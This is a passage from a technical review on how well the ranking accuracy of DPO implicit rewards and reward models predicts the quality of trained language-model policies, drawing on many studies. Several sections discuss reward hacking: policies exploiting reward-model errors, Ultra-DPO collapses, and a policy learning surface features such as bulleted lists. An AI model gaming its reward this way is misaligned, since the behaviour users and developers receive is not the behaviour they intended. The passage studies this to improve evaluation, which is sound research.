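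Ordinary fine-tuning changes the whole network, which weakens the effect, but Razin and colleagues still saw it when they trained on UltraFeedback and then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. Implicit rewards generally ranked the altered responses less accurately than explicit rewards did. This is a bad sign for validation, because even a policy that has learned the intended behavior will word its responses differently from those in the test set.

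He et al. tested the implicit reward on the policy's own output. At five points during training, they sampled two responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts and checked whether the implicit reward and GPT-5.2 preferred the same one. The two agreed on 60.3% of pairs a fifth of the way through training and on 54.6% at the end, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the drop may reflect harder comparisons rather than a worse implicit reward, because two samples from a better policy may be closer in quality.

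A weak signal can still improve a policy. *On the Limited Generalization Capability* applies iterative DPO, which resembles online DPO but collects new pairs in rounds, to Gemma 2B. After ordinary DPO, the model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 was 10.1%. Two further rounds raised it to 11.1% when the implicit reward was used to pick the winner of each pair, and to 13.9% when an explicit reward model was used instead.

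Relying more heavily on the implicit reward is risky. He and colleagues' method, Ultra-DPO, adds a term to the DPO objective that makes sampled responses more probable if their implicit reward is above average. Results on HH-RLHF depended strongly on the weight of this term:

| Weight of the added term | Highest win rate | Final win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| 0.01 | 83.9% | 83.9% |
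| 0.03 | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| 0.05 | 86.9% | 54.9% |
| 0.10 | 83.1% | 2.2% |

The term reinforces itself because making a response more probable raises its implicit reward, which leads the next update to raise its probability again. The collapses are therefore an imperfect measure of how inaccurate the implicit reward is.

### From scores to samples

Ranking every pair correctly does not determine what the policy writes, because the DPO loss depends only on differences within pairs. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible responses. The data contain two votes, one for the first response over the second and one for the second over the first. If the reference model makes all three equally likely, the loss is at its minimum whenever the policy gives the first two the same probability, even if it almost always writes the third.

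Now suppose that raters always prefer either of the first two responses to the third. A policy that splits its probability between the first two wins 67% of comparisons with the reference model, while a policy that puts almost all of it on the third wins 17%. The two policies have the same loss and accuracy on the dataset's pairs.

Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a recurrent network on one short sequence, then trained it on a single preference for that sequence over another. With DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, this network also ended up giving substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

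A policy can also write well but rank badly. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) followed *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) in using a strong model in place of human raters. This preference model, with 11 billion parameters, relabelled existing datasets and later judged the trained policies. Tang and colleagues trained policies of 770 million parameters with the IPO loss, either offline on the fixed relabelled pairs or online on pairs sampled from the current policy and labelled by a smaller preference model, which had been trained on the fixed pairs.

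The offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly by implicit reward. The online policies stayed at or below 50% but wrote better responses. Tang and colleagues point out that online training keeps changing the pairs, so the policy never fits a fixed set.

Length may help explain scores below 50%. As an online policy moves toward its own best responses, the dataset's responses tend to become less probable, and longer ones can lose more because they have more tokens. In the worked pair, the winner has 100 tokens and the loser has 60. If each token lost 0.05 in log-likelihood, the winner would fall by 5 and the loser by 3, and the pair would count as wrong only because the winner is longer.

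He et al. also found ranking accuracies below 50% among online methods that had moved far from the reference model. They interpret this as the policies exploiting the reward model. Tang et al.'s results make that interpretation uncertain, because their online policies had accuracies just as low but generated better responses.

### Accuracy and win rate during training

Chen and colleagues tracked likelihood ranking accuracy and win rate through one pass of DPO on HH-RLHF with Pythia 2.8B. GPT-4 judged the policy's responses to 500 prompts. Early in training, accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model's weights moved further from their starting point, accuracy continued to rise but win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still declining at that stage, so neither of the usual validation measures would have revealed the drop in win rate.

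Chen and colleagues then trained the same model with nine strengths of the reference term and compared the best model from each setting. Accuracy and win rate again moved together when the reference term was strong and the model stayed close to its starting point, but they moved in opposite directions when the model ended up further away. The researchers suspect that increasing the margins too much damages writing ability that the model acquired in pretraining. The prompts came from the training set, so this is not strictly a test on held-out data. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% also has a margin of error of 4.4 points.

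He et al. found a similar pattern with a larger model and held-out pairs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, then varied beta to obtain DPO policies at different KL divergences from the reference model. As the KL divergence grew, implicit-reward accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, but the win rate against the reference model, with GPT-5.2 as judge, peaked and then declined.

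Among three runs on the same data, a DPO policy had a win rate of 84.9% at a KL divergence of 16.9. The best run that continued from DPO, training on pairs ranked by the model's own implicit reward, had a win rate of 82.9% at a KL divergence of 61.6. But Ultra-DPO had a win rate of 87.8% at a KL divergence of 46.8, so a large KL divergence does not by itself mean worse responses.

Win rate can decline very little within a well-tuned run. In one of He and colleagues' DPO runs, it peaked at 84.7% and finished at 84.4%, a difference far too small to separate from noise. Using accuracy to decide when to stop that run would have done little harm, but using it to choose beta is riskier because accuracy keeps improving at settings that let the policy move too far from the reference model.

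He and colleagues also trained policies against a reward model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward score and win rate rose together over the whole range they tested. But the reward score can also keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, as Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Still, one advantage of the reward score over DPO's accuracy as a guide is that it comes from responses the policy wrote.

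Earlier studies found little or no relationship. Rafailov and colleagues varied the loss, the model size and beta, and found little or no correlation between implicit-reward accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models were better at both ranking and writing, and the correlation disappeared among models of the same size. Tang and colleagues likewise found little correlation among their offline policies.

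These results may be compatible with those of Chen and colleagues. If win rate first rises and then falls as accuracy improves, the correlation across all checkpoints can be near zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With weak regularisation, most of their runs performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

They fitted the hump with a formula that Gao and colleagues had developed for reward models. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence and $k_1$ and $k_2$ as constants,

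$$R(d) = d\,(k_1 - k_2\log d)$$

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{k_1/k_2 - 1}$. Estimating the constants requires win rates from both sides of the peak, so the formula does not help a developer find it in advance. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

### Online and offline training compared

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline policies on four tasks: summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat. Both kinds of training eventually made the policy worse, but online policies generally had higher win rates at the same KL divergence. They also reached a higher peak on every task, with the largest gaps on summarisation and helpfulness.

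Online training may have outperformed offline training because it covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This closed little of the gap on three of the four tasks, which suggests that it matters whether a pair reflects the responses the policy is producing at that point in training. On the chat task, however, offline training on the shuffled pairs came close to online performance.

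He et al. found no such general advantage for online training. The table gives some of their results, including those for RLOO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. Skywork is a publicly available reward model that was not used in the training.

| Method | Win rate on HH-RLHF (GPT-5.2) | Reward on HH-RLHF (Skywork) | Length-controlled win rate after UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | 84.3% | 6.56 | 68.7% |
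| DPO, online | 81.7% | 7.55 | 69.3% |
| IPO, offline | 84.5% | 8.54 | 72.4% |
| IPO, online | 83.4% | 8.92 | 74.6% |
| PPO | 80.9% | 7.84 | 72.8% |
| RLOO | 84.6% | 8.59 | 70.6% |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 8.15 | 73.3% |

At similarly low KL divergence from the reference model, DPO even had higher win rates than GRPO. The source of the labels may explain some of the conflict with Tang and colleagues. In their study, a model produced the labels and another model of the same family learned to imitate them, so the online policies probably received unusually reliable feedback. HH-RLHF contains human choices, which are harder for a reward model to predict, and the reward model's errors affect online training more than offline training.

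### Why win rate is the standard

All these studies treat win rate as the measure that accuracy should predict. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, defend this choice with a theorem. They consider every way of computing a single score for a model from a set of prompts, a comparison model and the probability that raters prefer one response to another. They then impose two requirements.

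The score must respect preferences. If there is only one prompt and each model has a single fixed response to it, the score must be an increasing function $h$ of the probability that raters prefer the evaluated model's response.

The score must also account for prevalence, or how common each response is. If a model behaves like model A 70% of the time and like model B 30%, its score must be 0.7 times A's plus 0.3 times B's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of comparison models.

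The result follows quickly. Any model is a mixture of models that always write one particular response, weighted by how often it writes each. The prevalence rule therefore breaks its score into a weighted average over single responses, and the preference rule fixes the value of each one. With $y$ from the evaluated model and $y_0$ from the comparison model, the score has to be

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0\mid x)\big)\big]$$

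When $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

Ranking accuracy violates the prevalence rule. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 30% to the preferred response in a pair and 10% to the rejected one, while another model assigns 2% and 10%. The first model scores 1 on the pair and the second scores 0. An equal mixture of the two assigns 16% to the preferred response and 10% to the rejected one, so it scores 1, but the rule requires 0.5, the average of the two models' scores.

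The theorem does not specify $h$, and the choice can change which model ranks higher. Suppose raters prefer model A's responses to the comparison model's 60% of the time on every prompt, and prefer model B's 95% of the time on half the prompts and 20% on the other half. A has the higher ordinary win rate, at 60% to 57.5%. If $h$ is the log-odds, B has the higher average, at 0.78 to 0.41. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparing average log-odds is equivalent to comparing average rewards.

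The prevalence rule is also a substantive assumption. It excludes any score that depends on a model's worst response or on the variety of its responses, and a developer worried about rare but dangerous answers may care about both. Zhang and Ranganath's claim covers only what preference data alone can justify.

They use the theorem to explain why a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate. With a fixed dataset, the loss does not measure how often the policy writes responses outside that dataset. Sampling the pairs from the policy does not fully solve the problem. Two equally good answers to a prompt give a loss of at least 0.69, whereas one excellent and one terrible answer can give a loss near zero because raters' preference between them is easy to predict.

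Zhang and Ranganath found that optimising win rate directly did not reliably produce better policies. They trained Pythia 2.8B on two datasets with reinforcement learning objectives based on win rate, and win rates against the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%. Runs with lower training loss tended to have a higher win rate on test prompts, a relationship that DPO's loss does not guarantee. They attribute the poor results to optimisation difficulty, and recommend that people using DPO choose checkpoints by win rate.

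### Judges have biases too

One objection to that advice is that the theorem concerns raters' true preferences, while a measured win rate depends on the judge. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which language model judges failed to detect that a response had violated its instructions. In experiments by He and colleagues, the judges disagreed about which methods were best. Of the ten methods compared with Ultra-DPO on HH-RLHF, offline DPO ranked third according to GPT-5.2 and last according to Skywork.

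Some biases are manageable. If a judge decides a share $s$ of comparisons purely by position, showing the responses in random order turns a true win rate $w$ into

$$(1-s)\,w + \frac{s}{2}$$

With $s$ at 20%, a true win rate of 80% appears as 74%. The measured differences between policies shrink, but the policies stay in the same order as long as $s$ is the same for all of them.

A preference for long answers is harder to remove, because training can exploit it. Length mattered little after UltraFeedback training, where correcting for it changed the win rates that He and colleagues measured by at most 1.4 points. It may matter more early in training, when accuracy and win rate rise together. Rafailov and colleagues found that implicit rewards were most closely tied to length when the policy was near the reference model. If raters and judges both favour longer answers, accuracy and win rate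 could both rise partly because the policy's answers are getting longer.

Judge bias cannot be the whole explanation. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the same model labelled the pairs and judged the policies, so both measures used the same standard, with the same biases. Accuracy still failed to predict win rate. Using held-out accuracy instead of win rate would not avoid bias, because the labels also reflect the labellers' own preferences about length and style.

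Sampling error is a more practical limit on choosing by win rate. With 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 84% has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, which is small enough to rule out a badly chosen beta. He and colleagues' DPO run had a difference of only 0.3 points between its peak and final win rates, and reducing the margin of error to that size would take about 56,000 prompts.

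## Held-out reward model accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it

Developers who use a separate reward model measure held-out accuracy on that model but deploy a policy trained with it. During that training, the reward model scores thousands of the policy's own responses, which no dataset contains. Held-out accuracy therefore predicts the policy's quality only if a reward model that ranks the held-out pairs well also gives useful scores to these responses.

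Developers use those scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm such as PPO, RLOO or GRPO uses the scores to update the policy.

Best-of-n usually stays closer to the starting policy. The responses it selects have a KL divergence from that policy of about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for 16 samples and 6.2 for 1,280. The DPO policy trained by He and colleagues reached 16.9. The further a method moves from the starting policy, the more chances it has to find responses that the reward model overrates.

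### Reward models with known errors

Researchers need to train policies on many different reward models to test whether a reward model's held-out accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained on it. Many researchers, including Tang and colleagues, evaluate the policies with a model instead of human raters and treat its scores, called the gold reward, as the truth.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same 112,000 or so pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, giving 90 combinations. They optimised the same Llama model against every reward model, once with best-of-1,280 sampling and once with PPO without a KL penalty.

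They measured the outcome as the share of the achievable improvement:

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimised against the substitute, and $\pi^*$ the policy optimised against the gold reward. If the gold reward rises by 2.0 under $\pi^*$ and by 1.2 under $\pi$, the share is 0.6.

The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models of nearly equal accuracy still produced quite different policies. Wen and colleagues also checked where the policy from the most accurate substitute ranked among the nine. The average of one divided by its rank, which would be 0.5 for a policy that always came second, was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO.

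These correlations are less certain than 90 combinations suggest, because they come from only ten reward models. When Wen and colleagues varied the KL penalty in a further experiment with the same reward models, the correlation for PPO without a penalty was 0.48 rather than the earlier 0.61. A penalty of 0.05 raised the correlation to 0.67 but made accuracy a worse guide to the single best reward model, with the mean reciprocal rank falling from 0.52 to 0.40.

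Flipping labels at random also produces an unusually uniform set of reward models, which differ mainly in how much label noise they were trained on. Wen and colleagues trained another set on different amounts of data, and the correlation between accuracy and policy quality was much lower for these models. They suspect that the models' accuracies were too similar to distinguish them.

### How much of a gain is real

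Suppose that a reward model's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution, with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$. If a policy's average score rises by some amount, its gold reward then rises by only a share $s$ of that amount:

$$s = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}$$

Wen and colleagues calculated numerically how this share depends on the accuracy $a$. A standard formula for the normal distribution gives the answer exactly:

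$$s = \sin^2\!\big(180^\circ \times (a - \tfrac12)\big)$$

When a reward model's held-out accuracy is 60%, about 10% of the apparent gain is real. The share rises to 35% at 70% accuracy, 65% at 80% and 90% at 90%. A few points of accuracy therefore matter a good deal in the range where many reward models fall.

Under these assumptions, more optimisation never makes the policy worse, because $s$ is positive for any accuracy above 50%. The experiments did not always show this. With one gold reward, the gold score hardly fell however far best-of-n sampling went. With another, it declined under nearly all the substitute reward models, although their accuracies were similar. In the second case, the noise cannot have been independent of the response. Some responses must have scored high because the reward model overrated them, and best-of-n sampling selects for such responses.

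Held-out accuracy counts every ranking mistake equally, even though only some mistakes change which response best-of-n sampling selects. For example, two reward models might rank the same four responses to a prompt, with the first swapping the best two and the second swapping the worst two. Each model ranks five of the six pairs correctly, but best-of-four sampling returns the second-best response with the first model and the best response with the second.

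### Which validation pairs predict best

Since errors on some responses matter more than on others, the choice of validation pairs should affect how well accuracy predicts policy quality. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using responses from the model that will be optimised. With those responses, the correlation was 0.64 for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO, compared with 0.75 and 0.61 for RewardBench's original mixture.

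The quality of the responses mattered more. Accuracy predicted the outcome of best-of-n better when the winning responses were middling and the losing ones were poor, and it predicted the outcome of PPO better when the winning responses were among the best and the losing ones were middling. PPO changes the policy more, so by the end of training the reward model is mostly comparing good responses with each other.

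Reward model accuracy on a given type of prompt correlated more strongly with the outcome on that type under best-of-n than under PPO. Under best-of-n, the correlation was 0.72 for coding and 0.61 for mathematics. Under PPO, the correlation for mathematics fell to 0.15. One possible reason is that PPO trains on all the prompts together, so errors on one type can change the policy's behaviour on another.

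A validation set can also contain more than two responses per prompt. Five responses form ten pairs, and using all ten instead of one raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Because the larger set also used more responses, Wen and colleagues ran another comparison with the total number of responses held constant. A thousand responses can make 500 pairs on 500 prompts, or 2,000 pairs on 200 prompts. The second arrangement generally predicted better, although its advantage shrank as the total grew. This is compatible with the loss of precision from pairs that share a prompt, because the second arrangement has four times as many pairs.

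Raters' time is often the main constraint. Wen and colleagues simulated raters who made mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry model, had them sort responses by comparing two at a time, and counted the comparisons. An efficient method sorts five responses in at most seven comparisons, which gives an order for all ten pairs. For the same number of comparisons, collecting more responses per prompt made reward model accuracy a better predictor of policy quality under best-of-n, although the returns diminished quickly when the total number of comparisons was small. There was no significant gain for PPO.

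### Why a perfectly accurate model can teach slowly

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that these gaps matter for reinforcement learning even when the ranking contains no errors.

Leaving the KL penalty aside, the direction in which reinforcement learning moves the policy on one prompt is

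$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the policy's responses to the prompt. A response counts only to the extent that its reward differs from that average. If all the responses that the policy is likely to write score about the same, every term is small and the policy hardly moves. The objective is then nearly flat around the starting policy.

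The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the variance of the scores over responses sampled from the policy. It equals half the average squared gap between two independent samples:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Accuracy depends on the sign of these gaps, and variance depends on their size.

Suppose a policy almost always writes one of three equally likely responses, with gold rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. One reward model scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and gives very high or very low scores only to responses that the policy almost never writes. It ranks every response correctly, but its variance on the three responses is 900 times smaller than the gold reward's, and its initial push on the policy is 30 times weaker. Another model scores the same three responses 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. It ranks one of the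 three pairs incorrectly, but it pushes the policy toward the best response as strongly as the gold reward would.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the starting variance, averaged over the training prompts, to the power $-1/3$. A 900-fold drop in variance therefore raises this lower bound about tenfold. The bound applies to both the gold reward and the reward used in training. It holds because low variance makes the higher derivatives of the objective small as well as the initial gradient, so the gradient cannot grow quickly.

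A further theorem concerns a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each response. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to raise the gold reward by a given amount. There is also a reward model that ranks at most $2/N$ of the pairs correctly but makes training fast, where $N$ is the number of possible responses. With 1,000 possible responses, that is an accuracy of at most 0.2%. This second model scores one good response far above the rest and can rank all the others backwards. The theorem does not show that preference training produces such models.

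In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, multiplying every score by a constant to increase their variance left the results much the same. A factor of 10 raises the variance 100-fold, but it does not change which responses the reward model separates. It also amplifies the noise in the gradient, which the algorithm has to estimate from a handful of samples.

### Variance and accuracy in training runs

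In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used an openly available reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward and relabelled UltraFeedback with it. They trained five reward models on different mixes of pairs, with on-policy pairs for some prompts and UltraFeedback's own pairs for the rest. The on-policy pairs were sampled from the starting policy, a fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B. A sixth reward model was the gold reward with its scores moved closer together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale and trained the policy against each with RLOO.

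| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

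The squeezed model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

These are the correlations between each property and the rise in gold reward after one pass:

| Property | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
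| Reward variance | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.51 | −0.54 |
| Variance and accuracy, averaged | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The negative values come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so they do not mean that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues say that another selection of models could give a different relationship. The five ordinary reward models fall in the same order whether ranked by on-policy accuracy or by variance, so those runs cannot show which of the two made the difference. The evidence for a separate effect of variance comes mainly from the squeezed model.

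The table shows how misleading off-policy pairs can be. A developer who validated the five ordinary models on UltraFeedback's responses would have chosen the one trained without on-policy pairs. Of the five, that model had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own responses and the lowest variance.

### What accuracy still protects against

High reward variance makes a policy move quickly in whatever direction raises the reward model's score. When Razin and colleagues continued training, policies trained on imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner than the policy trained on the gold reward, and their gold reward sometimes fell. The worst reward hacking tended to occur with reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback's responses but not on the policy's. Policies trained on more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence.

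Results with four publicly available reward models were similar. The one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every starting policy, and training on it raised its own reward the most. The gold reward did not rise correspondingly, because the model was inaccurate. The most accurate of the four did not always produce the best policy either, and the model that did differed between starting policies. Razin and colleagues prove that this can happen because a reward model can give widely different scores to one policy's typical responses and nearly identical scores to another's, so no single leaderboard ranking can be right for every policy.

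A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling. The method uses only the order of the scores, so it selects the best response whether that response leads by 0.01 or by 10. An imperfect model is not guaranteed to be optimal, and the quality of its selections depends on which pairs it ranks incorrectly.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Some ranking errors may do no damage at all. In April 2026, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sorted reward errors by their effect on the policy during reinforcement learning. Their analysis uses a simple policy in which each response has a logit, a number that determines its probability relative to the others. If the responses share no features, the logit of response $y$ changes at the rate

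$$\pi_\theta(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

A response therefore gains only if its reward is above the policy's current average, and it gains slowly if the policy rarely writes it.

Two kinds of reward model error therefore do little harm. If a response scores below the average, training makes it less likely, and its exact score matters little unless it was the best response available. A wrong score also has almost no influence on training when the policy hardly ever writes that response.

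A reward model's best-known harmful error is giving a bad response the highest score, which can lead to reward hacking. Giving a bad response a middling score can also do harm. If the policy produces that response often, training may raise its probability at the expense of rarer, better responses and then stall.

Shang and colleagues make the more surprising claim that a reward model's error can help the policy. Suppose the policy writes the best response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time, and one of many bad responses the rest of the time, with gold rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 respectively. The average reward is −0.44, so the best response's logit grows at a rate of 0.0144 and the mediocre one's at 0.372, about 26 times as fast. The best response loses probability at first, and the policy concentrates on the mediocre one. If the reward model instead wrongly scores the mediocre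 response at −1, that response's logit starts to fall, the best response's logit grows at 0.0198, and the policy moves directly toward the best response.

Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response's starting probability, $p$, is low enough. Their bounds on the time needed grow as $p^{-14/13}$ with the correct reward and $p^{-1}$ with the wrong one. The guaranteed saving is therefore large in absolute terms, but the ratio between the bounds grows slowly, as $p^{-1/13}$. The saving also depends on the responses having little in common, because learning a mediocre response that resembles the best one need not slow learning of the best one.

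The same kind of stall occurred in an experiment with a language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Each prompt came with two constraints that a program could check. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that met both could lead it to learn both. This pattern did not always hold, and partial credit sometimes worked where all-or-nothing rewards failed.

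### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turned part of this analysis into a validation measure. Harm-aware accuracy counts a pair as correct if

$$r(x,y_l) < \max\big\{r(x,y_w),\ \bar r(x)\big\}$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of responses that the starting policy writes to the prompt. Ordinary accuracy requires the loser to score below the winner. Here it is enough for the loser to score below the policy's average, since training would then push it down anyway. If a reward model gives the winner 0.2 and the loser 0.4, the pair counts as correct when the average is 0.9 and as wrong when it is 0.3. For a prompt with several losers, the condition applies to the highest-scoring one.

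The measure is never lower than ordinary accuracy, and it depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If the policy is much stronger than the models that wrote the validation responses, its own responses may score above nearly everything in the dataset. Nearly every pair then counts as correct, and the measure no longer distinguishes between reward models.

To test harm-aware accuracy, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, using RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts. They ran every combination three times and measured the rise in gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better with that rise than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain than choosing by ordinary accuracy. Giving more weight to pairs that the policy was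 likely to write did not consistently help.

Even the improved correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.55 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so any one of the positive correlations could be due to chance. The main evidence for the new measure is that it brought similar improvements in several settings, including another set of prompts, another gold reward and win rates from a GPT judge. Shang and colleagues also found that accuracy on a public benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicted the outcome much less well than accuracy on the training prompts.

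### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to the RewardBench benchmark. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. In five of the areas, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth tests whether it treats equally good answers alike, such as "red" and "green" when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow.

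The benchmark score predicts best-of-n performance well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The benchmark score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average result.

They then trained the same Tülu model with PPO against 17 reward models and measured each resulting policy's average score on nine tasks. The model averaged 54.1 before PPO, and its published DPO version averaged 60.3. Poor reward models gave poor results, but all those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the policy to about the level of the DPO version.

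Some high-scoring reward models did much worse in PPO training because they did not match the policy. The largest drop occurred when the reward model had a different lineage from the policy, for example starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct when the policy was the Tülu model. Both descend from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts came from a different source than the PPO prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own policy's lineage instead of downloading the finished model.

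### A benchmark tied to human votes

Most of these studies measure outcomes with a gold reward or a set of tasks, but Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human judgments in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that combines 16,038 human votes with responses whose correctness a program can check.

Nine reward models scored the same responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 16 for each of 8,000 prompts. The top-scoring response became the winner, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the loser. The researchers trained one copy of Llama on each resulting dataset with DPO, then put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models. Visitors cast 12,190 votes.

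The nine policies finished with ratings between 1172 and 1216 on the site's scale, compared with 1178 for untrained Llama. The best policy would beat the worst in about 56% of comparisons. Four of the nine were rated slightly below the untrained model, but the margins of error are about ten points, so those four may be no worse.

Accuracy on the human votes predicted these ratings better than the other measures did, with a Pearson correlation of up to 0.77. A reward model's ability to reproduce the overall ranking of 20 chatbots had almost no predictive value. Accuracy in a reward model's weaker subject areas was a slightly better predictor than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

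With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. DPO is also a less demanding test than reinforcement learning, as Frick and colleagues acknowledge. Each reward model labelled a fixed set of responses once, so the policy could not search for new responses that the reward model overrated.

### Two judges with equal scores

A case from February 2026 shows what can happen when the policy does have that chance. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied generative reward models, which are language models that write out a rationale before naming the better response. Two such judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost the same accuracy:

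| Test set | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| PPE human votes | 65.1% | 65.2% |

Lai and colleagues trained two Qwen3-8B policies by reinforcement learning, one with Qwen3-14B as the judge and the other with RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, but the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

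Their explanation is that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for a bad reason, such as choosing a comforting reply to an upset user because it contained a bulleted list. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to produce bulleted lists without becoming more comforting. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro compare each rationale with a reference. Among correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the rationale missed the real reason in 59% of cases for RRM-32B and 40% for Qwen3-14B.

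Lai and colleagues compared seven judges. The average result on eight benchmarks of the policy trained with each judge had a Pearson correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the judge's ordinary accuracy, and 0.92 to 0.96 with a stricter accuracy that counted a judgment as correct only if its rationale was also sound.

The contrast depends heavily on the single collapsed run. Recomputing the correlations from the published scores without RRM-32B gives a different picture:

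| Test set | Accuracy, seven judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | With sound rationale, seven judges | With sound rationale, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE human votes | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Ordinary accuracy predicted policy quality fairly well among the six judges that did not cause a collapse, but it did not predict the collapse, which was the most important failure. Six or seven judges are too few to establish how much the rationale check adds. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote most of the reference rationales it later checked against, so the measure partly rewards agreement with Gemini.

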